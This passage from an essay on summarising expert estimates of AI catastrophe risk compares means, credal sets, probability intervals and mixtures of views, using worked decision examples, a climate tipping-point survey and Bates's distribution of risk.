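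A third option is to pay a small fee to find out the weather, then use the allergy treatment if it is sunny and the other treatment if it is cloudy. Each doctor thinks their own preferred treatment has a 60% chance of working and that choosing by the weather has only a 56% chance. In a 50/50 average of their views, either treatment alone has a 50% chance of working, but choosing by the weather still has a 56% chance. Someone who relied on the average would therefore pay for information that both doctors consider useless.

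Seidenfeld and colleagues limit their objection to plans that someone chooses all at once. If the decision comes in stages, starting with whether to pay to see the weather, they think Levi's own approach would also reject paying, with or without convexity.

There is also a good reply on Levi's behalf. A reader who doesn't know which group of AI experts is right should treat a first disaster as strong evidence for the high group, and should then expect a second. That reader is right to jump from 32.6% to 78.5%, even though no expert would. The reply is much less convincing in the medical case, where it means treating sunshine as evidence that the doctor who predicted it is also the better judge of allergies.

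Whether to include the compromises therefore depends on what the set is for. An undecided person may reasonably include them as possible opinions of their own. A set describing a panel's opinions should leave them out, because nobody on the panel holds them. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) draws a related distinction. A set that represents a person's willingness to bet shouldn't differ from its hull, but if the set lists candidates for one true probability, it is reasonable to require each candidate to respect independence.

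Kyburg and Pittarelli also argue that acting on a compromise can cost money. Suppose a bettor thinks that a coin has a fixed chance of landing heads, somewhere from 10% to 50%, and that tosses are independent. Averaging each outcome's probability at the two extremes gives a 13% chance of two heads and a 17% chance of heads followed by tails. An opponent can then offer two bets that look fair at those probabilities but lose the bettor money on average whenever the true chance of heads is strictly between 10% and 50%. At 30%, the average loss is $10 a round.

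If the true probability is exactly 10% or 50%, however, the bets break even, so the loss arises only if the truth may lie between those extremes. If one of two groups of experts must be right, a bet priced at a weighted average of their views can't lose on average under both groups' views. The argument also relies on many rounds of betting, and human extinction can happen only once. The argument is therefore a weaker reason to reject the compromises than the loss of shared beliefs about independence.

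### When the gap changes a decision

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a government has three options:

- Option A does nothing, so the expected loss is 100p, where p is the probability of catastrophe.
- Option B costs 10 and reduces the damage from a catastrophe to 40, for an expected loss of 10 + 40p.
- Option C costs 35 and removes the risk completely.

A and B are equally good when 100p = 10 + 40p, which gives p = 1/6. B and C are equally good when 10 + 40p = 35, which gives p = 0.625. A is therefore best when p is below about 16.7%, B is best between there and 62.5%, and C is best above 62.5%.

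| Probability of catastrophe | Loss with A | Loss with B | Loss with C | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (low group) | 1 | 10.4 | 35 | A |
| 80% (high group) | 80 | 42 | 35 | C |
| 32.6% (mean) | 32.6 | 23.0 | 35 | B |

A minister who acts on the mean will choose B, which no expert on the panel would choose, while one who acts on the median or the geometric mean of odds will choose A.

With a credal set, the minister also needs a rule for choosing when the probabilities in it favour different options. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best at one or more of the probabilities in the set. The rule permits all three options if the set is the hull, because B is best at 32.6% and at many other probabilities between 1% and 80%. It permits only A and C if the set is either the bare points or the two narrow intervals.

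Levi proposed the rule only for convex sets, as *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021) points out. In *Set-based Bayesianism* (1996), Kyburg and Pittarelli keep the rule but drop the convexity requirement. In their earlier paper, they constructed a similar case, in which a middle option was permissible only if the set was expanded to its convex hull, and complained that the hull causes "unnecessary indecisiveness".

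That complaint holds only if ruling out B is an improvement, but B is a good hedge. In the low group's view, A is the best option, B is 9.4 units worse and C is 34 units worse. In the high group's view, C is the best option, B is 7 units worse and A is 45 units worse. The decision theorist Leonard Savage proposed that a group should choose the option whose largest shortfall for any member is smallest. Here his rule selects B, the only option that the bare points exclude.

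A common reason for rejecting an option that no probability makes best doesn't apply to B either. Seidenfeld and colleagues cite a theorem that, for any such option, some random choice among the other options does better whatever happens. But no random choice between A and C would look better than B to both groups, because it would have to pick A more than 72% of the time to beat B in the low group's view and less than 16% of the time in the high group's view. The bare points rule out B only because nobody on the panel recommends it, which is worth telling a minister but doesn't show that choosing B would be a mistake.

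Two other rules, maximality and Γ-maximin, give the same result for the hull as for the bare points. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare both with E-admissibility in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Maximality rejects an option only if some single alternative is better at every probability in the set. No option in the example meets that condition, so maximality permits all three with either set. Γ-maximin picks the option with the best worst case. The three options' largest expected losses are 80, 42 and 35, so it selects C with either set. Only the ends of the range matter for these two rules, because expected losses change linearly with p.

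Under E-admissibility, the gap matters only if some option is best at a probability inside the gap but not at any probability outside it. If the government could choose only between A and C, the hull and the bare points would permit the same options. The same would be true if B cost 25, because B would then never be best.

The gap doesn't affect this choice in the closest real case, the 2023 adversarial collaboration, either. The sceptics would all choose A, the median concerned participant, at 20%, would choose B, and nobody finished above 55%. The participants' estimates and their hull therefore both permit A and B and exclude C. Before arguing about whether to report the hull or the separate figures, a summariser can check whether it would change the decision at hand.

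### Probability intervals for climate tipping points

Climate researchers have already used imprecise probabilities for large, unprecedented events. For *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler, Hall and colleagues surveyed scientists between October 2005 and April 2006 about five major changes, including the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. Of the 52 experts who took part, 43 gave probabilities.

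Each expert gave a lower and an upper probability that the change would be triggered by 2200, for each of three levels of warming. To reduce overconfidence, Kriegler and colleagues first asked each expert whether the change was more likely than not, and which verbal descriptions of its likelihood they could rule out. The expert then gave cautious bounds, and a computer program checked the answers for consistency. The experts could revise their answers after seeing the compiled results.

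A third of the climate experts' intervals covered at least half of the range from 0% to 100%. The lower bound was zero in 71% of the intervals for low warming, compared with 10% for high warming. An expert could express concern through the upper bound and doubt through the lower one. Surveys of AI researchers could use the same format. A researcher who won't give a single p(doom) might be willing to say "between 0 and 20%", although nine of the climate experts declined to give even an interval.

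Despite the vagueness, Kriegler and colleagues could use the survey to calculate that the probability of triggering at least one of the five changes was at least 16% with warming of 2–4°C and at least 56% with warming above 4°C. The upper bounds were close to 100% and therefore almost uninformative, but the lower bounds were high enough to challenge the common description of such changes as high-consequence, low-probability events.

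Kriegler and colleagues calculated these bounds by averaging the experts' lower and upper probabilities separately, not by taking the lowest and highest answers. For each change, they used the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about it. They doubted that equal weights were justified, so they also let each expert's weight vary by up to 50% or 100% around the equal share and recorded the lowest and highest results. The lower bounds of 16% and 56% come from the 100% variation. With equal weights, they were 36% and 69%.

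Applying this method to the example panel shows a risk. Each expert there gave one number, so the lower and upper probabilities are the same. With weights that always add up to 1, the results are:

- With equal weights, the interval shrinks to a single point, the mean of 32.6%.
- With weights that vary by up to 50%, it runs from 16.8% to 48.4%.
- With weights that vary by up to 100%, it runs from 1% to 64.2%.

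The interval from 16.8% to 48.4% contains no expert's estimate. It also lies within the range where option B is best, so only option B would be E-admissible, even though nobody on the panel recommends it. An interval can therefore misdescribe a divided panel as badly as an average can. Anyone who reports an interval should say whether it shows the range of the experts' answers, each expert's uncertainty or the effect of changing the weights.

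The climate study prints every expert's interval beside the combined one, which would mislead readers on its own because it hides how the experts divided and why. For a shift towards more persistent El Niño conditions, the experts' intervals divide into two groups as warming increases. Two experts relied on comparisons of climate models that found no consistent trend. Others expected the shift to become more likely, as it did in the models that best reproduce the tropical Pacific.

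### What a set leaves out

A credal set containing 1% and 80% doesn't show how many experts hold each view. The split could be six to four or 999 to one. Leaving out the headcount avoids treating it as a probability, but readers need it to know what the field thinks. On its own, the set gives a lone dissenter the same prominence as a large majority. Adding a weight to each view would turn the set into a mixture.

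A set of p(doom) figures also leaves out the experts' other beliefs, which may affect how much to trust each expert. Kyburg and Pittarelli imagine a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. One puts New Jersey at 85% and the other at 90%, so they seem equally sensible, but the second also tells him that Nixon is certainly an extraterrestrial.

A set also doesn't give a single price for a bet. Using the mean, a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens is worth £32.60. Using the set of 1% and 80%, or its hull, the ticket is worth buying below £1 and selling above £80, but the set doesn't determine what to do at prices in between.

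This can lead to poor choices when people make decisions one after another. The philosopher Adam Elga made this point in 2010 with two bets. The first wins £15 if the event doesn't happen and loses £10 if it does. The second wins £15 if the event happens and loses £10 if it doesn't. Someone whose credal set is 1% and 80% values the first bet at between −£5 and £14.75 and the second at between −£9.75 and £10. Refusing either bet on its own seems reasonable, but refusing both means giving up the guaranteed £5 profit from taking both.

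Elga concluded that rational people should have precise probabilities. Critics found decision rules for credal sets that forbid refusing both bets, and he accepted the correction, although those rules give odd results in other cases. A simpler precaution is to evaluate the two bets together as one plan, since taking both is better than refusing both under every probability in the set. Governments often can't do this, because different departments make decisions about AI in different years.

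## Reporting the estimates as a mixture of views

For the example panel, a mixture lists 1% with weight 0.6 and 80% with weight 0.4. Readers can understand those weights in two ways.

In a descriptive mixture, a weight is the share of respondents who hold a view, so a weight of 0.4 on the high group means that four in ten respondents said 80%. In an opinion mixture, a weight is somebody's probability that a view is right, so the same 0.4 means that this person sees a 40% chance that the high group understands AI correctly. Anyone can check a descriptive weight by counting responses, but two careful readers of the same panel can choose different opinion weights.

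### Why a share of experts is not a probability

If four experts in ten say the risk is 80%, it does not follow that there is a 40% chance that the risk is 80%. Keith warned against this inference in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996).

A simple model shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose a reader starts out undecided and believes that exactly one of the two views is right. She also thinks each expert had a 60% chance of picking the right one. Each expert who chose the low view then multiplies her odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each expert who chose the high view divides them by 1.5. The result depends on whether the experts worked separately:

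- If all ten did, the low view has a net lead of two experts. The odds in its favour are 1.5², or 2.25, which is a probability of 69%.
- If the four experts at 80% all took their view from one book, they count as one expert. The low view then has a net lead of five and a probability of 88%.
- If the six experts at 1% copied one another and the other four worked separately, the low view is three experts behind and has a probability of 23%.

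The low group's share of the panel is 60% in all three cases.

The share also depends on whom the organiser invites. Adding four safety specialists who all say 80% would raise the high group's share from 40% to 57% without any new evidence about AI. Even if the ten experts were a random sample from a large field, the 95% confidence interval for the high group's share of that field would run from about 12% to 74%. If everyone in the field said either 1% or 80%, the corresponding range for the field's mean estimate would be about 11% to 59%.

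An opinion mixture can also include a view that nobody on the panel holds. A reader who suspects that both groups are wrong might give a weight of 0.2 to a third view, that the probability of catastrophe is 20%, and divide the remaining 0.8 between the groups six to four. Her overall probability would be 30.1%. A descriptive mixture can't include the third view, because no respondent gave it.

### What a mixture adds to its mean

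For a bet on a single yes-or-no event, only the weighted mean matters, as the urn example showed. The separate views matter when new evidence arrives or when a decision involves several events. The following examples use an opinion mixture in which a reader gives the low view a 60% chance of being right and the high view a 40% chance.

Suppose a warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 on the high view and a 20% chance on the low view. Whether or not it appears, the probability of catastrophe stays at 80% on the high view and 1% on the low view.

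The undecided reader should still change her estimate. The chance that the high view is right and the sign appears is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the chance that the low view is right and the sign appears is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the sign appears, the high view's weight therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.24/0.36, or about 0.67, and her overall probability of catastrophe becomes 0.67 × 80% + 0.33 × 1%, or about 53.7%.

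| | Chance of this result | Weight on the high view | Probability of catastrophe | Comparison panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone looks | | 0.40 | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| The sign appears | 36% | 0.67 | 53.7% | 32.6% |
| The sign does not appear | 64% | 0.25 | 20.8% | 32.6% |

The comparison panel's mean stays at 32.6% because all ten members hold the same view, and under that view the sign doesn't change the probability of catastrophe. Someone who knows only a panel's mean can't tell whether the sign should change it.

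The 2023 adversarial collaboration's question about self-copying AI is a real example of this. The concerned group thought a "yes" was 25 times as likely as the sceptics did, so a "yes" would raise an undecided reader's weight on the concerned view from 50% to 96%.

New evidence is useful to a government only if it could change a decision. In the earlier example, doing nothing (A) was best below 16.7%, partial protection (B) was best between 16.7% and 62.5%, and removing the risk completely (C) was best above that. Checking for one warning sign would not change the choice, because the probability of catastrophe would be 53.7% if the sign appeared and 20.8% if it didn't, and B is best in both cases. Checking for two such signs, independent within each view, could change it. If both appeared, the probability would be 68.7% and C would be best. If neither did, it would be 12.3% and A would be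 best.

The mixture also gives an upper limit on what research into the disagreement is worth. Without further evidence, the government chooses B and expects to lose 23.0 units. If it first learned which view is right, it would choose A under the low view and lose 1 unit, or choose C under the high view and lose 35. Its expected loss would then be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 35 = 14.6 units, so the research is worth at most 23.0 − 14.6 = 8.4 units. For the comparison panel, this research would be worth nothing, because there are no rival views to choose between.

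Keeping the views separate also matters when the same disagreement affects several events, as in the earlier example of two companies, where both groups consider a disaster at one independent of a disaster at the other.

| Outcome | Mixture of 1% and 80% | Comparison panel at 32.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company has a disaster | 60.4% | 45.4% |
| Exactly one does | 14.0% | 43.9% |
| Both do | 25.6% | 10.6% |

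The expected number of disasters is 0.65 in both columns. But an emergency planner who used only the mean would put the chance of two disasters at less than half its value under the mixture, and would overestimate the chance of at least one. With five companies, the chance of at least one disaster would be 43% under the mixture and 86% for the comparison panel.

### An attempt to publish a distribution of risk

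In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow, tried to replace a single estimate with a distribution. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a contest for work that might change Open Philanthropy's views on AI (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. The survey answers behind the essay are now several years old, so its results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as current estimates.

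Bates adapted a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which catastrophe requires six steps to happen in turn. The version in the essay assumes someone has invented artificial general intelligence (AGI) and covers only catastrophes caused by AI outside human control. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Fourteen considered themselves at least marginally expert.

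| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to use | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
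| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six (the product) | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The averages for the individual steps are geometric means of odds. The averages for direct estimates of the probability of catastrophe were somewhat higher, at 23.2% for all respondents and 39.1% for the experts.

Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate how likely humanity is to be alone in the universe. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave 1.6%, the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 results, as the best estimate.

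Low results are common because one low answer has a large effect on a product. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one to 10% cuts the result to 0.8%, while changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%, so one high answer wouldn't offset one low one.

This is a good reason to publish the distribution, but not to base decisions on 1.6%. If each of the 5,000 results is equally likely to be the true risk, the right probability for a bet or an expected loss is their ordinary mean, about 9.7%. The 5% of results that are 50% or higher would alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to that mean, which is already more than 1.6%. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 units, the expected loss from doing nothing is about 9.7 units, six times the loss calculated from the headline figure.

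The spread of the answers does not lower the ordinary mean either. When the draws for different steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the steps' ordinary means, however widely the answers vary. The fall from 18.7% to 9.7% comes from using ordinary means instead of geometric means of odds at each step. The further fall to 1.6% comes from applying the geometric mean of odds to the final results. That figure was also sensitive to extreme answers, rising to about 7% when Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question.

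Combining different people's answers can also produce a combination of beliefs that nobody holds. A simulated forecast might take its answer for one step from an optimist and for the next from a pessimist. In the earlier example of 16 experts and five steps, the mean is 6.0% if each expert is either optimistic or pessimistic about every step, but 2.9% if their answers to different steps are unrelated.

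Bates found only modest correlations between respondents' answers and considered independence a reasonable assumption. But keeping each respondent's six answers together gave a mean of about 17.3%, compared with 9.7% from the simulation. In the government's three-option example, the difference would be just enough to change the best choice from A to B.

The essay also moves from a descriptive mixture to an opinion mixture. The simulation shows how often combinations of survey answers produce a low risk estimate. Bates acknowledges that this frequency is the probability of living in a low-risk world only if those combinations are a fair guide to reality.

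Respondents gave one number per step, which is not enough to separate uncertainty about the world from disagreement between people. One person might say 50% because survival depends on something like a coin toss. Another might say 50% because the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk, or hard, with a 99% risk. Research could tell the second person which case is true, but it wouldn't help the first. Some respondents said that their opinion had two peaks and that the survey gave them no way to report this.

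The essay recommends more research into whether the risk is high or low, and separate plans for each case. This advice does not depend on the 1.6%. In a low-risk world, governments might treat AI much as they treat natural pandemics, while in a high-risk world they might give up many of its economic benefits to avoid catastrophe. The essay suggests concentrating on whether people could contain a misbehaving AI, the step where self-described experts differed most from the full group. This approach is a sensible use of a mixture if further research could settle the question.

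### Choosing the weights

An opinion mixture needs a method for setting its weights. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, survey models that give everyone equal influence, models that account for differences in accuracy, and models in which people revise their beliefs according to how much they respect one another. The choice makes a large difference for the example panel.

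| How the summariser sets the weights | Weight on the high view | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal by person | 40% | 32.6% |
| Equal by group | 50% | 40.5% |
| Each low-group member counts double for a better track record | 25% | 20.8% |
| The four experts at 80% count as one because they share a source | 14% | 12.3% |
| Left open between 25% and 50% | 25–50% | 20.8–40.5% |

Weighting each person equally is easy to explain and reproduce, but it gives more weight to whichever side has more people on the panel. Weighting each group equally removes that effect, but the result then depends on how the summariser divides the experts into groups. If the six experts at 1% were three academics and three forecasters, someone could count them as two groups. The high view's weight would then fall from a half to a third, and the mean from 40.5% to 27.3%.

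Weighting the views by track record would be the most attractive option if past accuracy showed who was right about catastrophe, but the 2022 tournament gave no sign that it does. The weights would also depend on which questions were used. The question about AI winning gold at the mathematics olympiad would alone multiply the odds in favour of the experts over the superforecasters by 3.7, while the one about carbon capture would count against the experts.

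In models of mutual respect, each person decides how much weight the others' views deserve. Suppose the low group gives the high group's view 10% of the weight, and the high group gives the low group's view 40%. After one round of averaging, the low group's estimate is 8.9% and the high group's is 48.4%. If they keep averaging with the same weights, everyone ends up at 16.8%. The low group has more influence on the result only because it defers less.

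That could be a serious problem on a panel with stubborn members. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's median moved 250 times as far, in percentage points, as the sceptics' median. A model that treated those changes as a measure of respect would give the sceptics more than 99% of the weight. It would also count the concerned participants' reactions to outside events as deference to the sceptics.

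A summariser can also leave the weights open and work out which weights would change the decision. The example panel's mean is 1% plus 79 percentage points times the weight on the high view, so Option B is best when that weight is between about 20% and 78%. A minister who is sure the weight is between 25% and 50% can choose B without settling on a number. If the four experts at 80% might all be repeating one source, their weight could fall below 20%, so the minister would have reason to check this before deciding.

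### A specimen summary

For most readers, a descriptive mixture with a clearly labelled mean is the safest summary, because it doesn't require the writer to decide who is right. The following version for the example panel adds an invented question and invented non-respondents:

Organisers asked 16 AI researchers: "What is the probability that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2100?" Ten gave a number, two declined to, one answered "I don't know" and three did not reply. Of the ten who gave a number, six said 1% and four said 80%. The mean of their answers is 32.6%.

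Reporting the group sizes keeps readers from assuming an even split or dismissing the high estimate as one person's view. Reporting the groups' centres, 1% and 80%, keeps them from taking 32.6% as a typical answer. On a real panel, people in each group would give different figures, so the summary should report each group's median.

The spread within each group shows whether the groups are as uniform and as far apart as their centres suggest. Here everyone in each group gave the same number. In the 2023 collaboration, the two groups' ranges nearly met, but a reader who saw only the medians would assume a wide gap. If the answers have a single peak, the summary should give the median and the range of the middle half of the answers instead of dividing people into groups.

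The mean is useful to readers who need a single probability and accept giving each person's estimate equal weight. The phrase "counting each person equally" shows that the organisers chose those weights and did not estimate how likely each group is to be right.

Without the number of refusals, a reader might think that 40% of the researchers contacted gave an estimate of 80%, when only four of the 16 (25%) did. The six missing estimates could also lie between the two groups.

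The reasons for missing answers matter too, and *Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial*, about a programme to reduce medication errors, is a good model for reporting them. Its researchers asked 34 experts for their opinions. Fifteen took part, four declined and 15 did not reply. Two of the four declined because they had already seen the trial's results, a reason unrelated to how optimistic they were about the programme. One participant answered two of the three questions but felt unable to answer the third.

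Answers of "I don't know" need their own category. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, the experts complained that they could report "very low confidence" on the questionnaire but could not say that a question was outside their expertise. A researcher who answers "I don't know" has given no estimate, unlike one who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% with little confidence, so recording "I don't know" as 50% or 0% would invent an opinion.

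Including the exact question keeps readers from comparing the figures with estimates for extinction alone or for a different deadline. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires a well-defined question whenever experts give probabilities, along with a record of their reasons. A longer summary should include those reasons.
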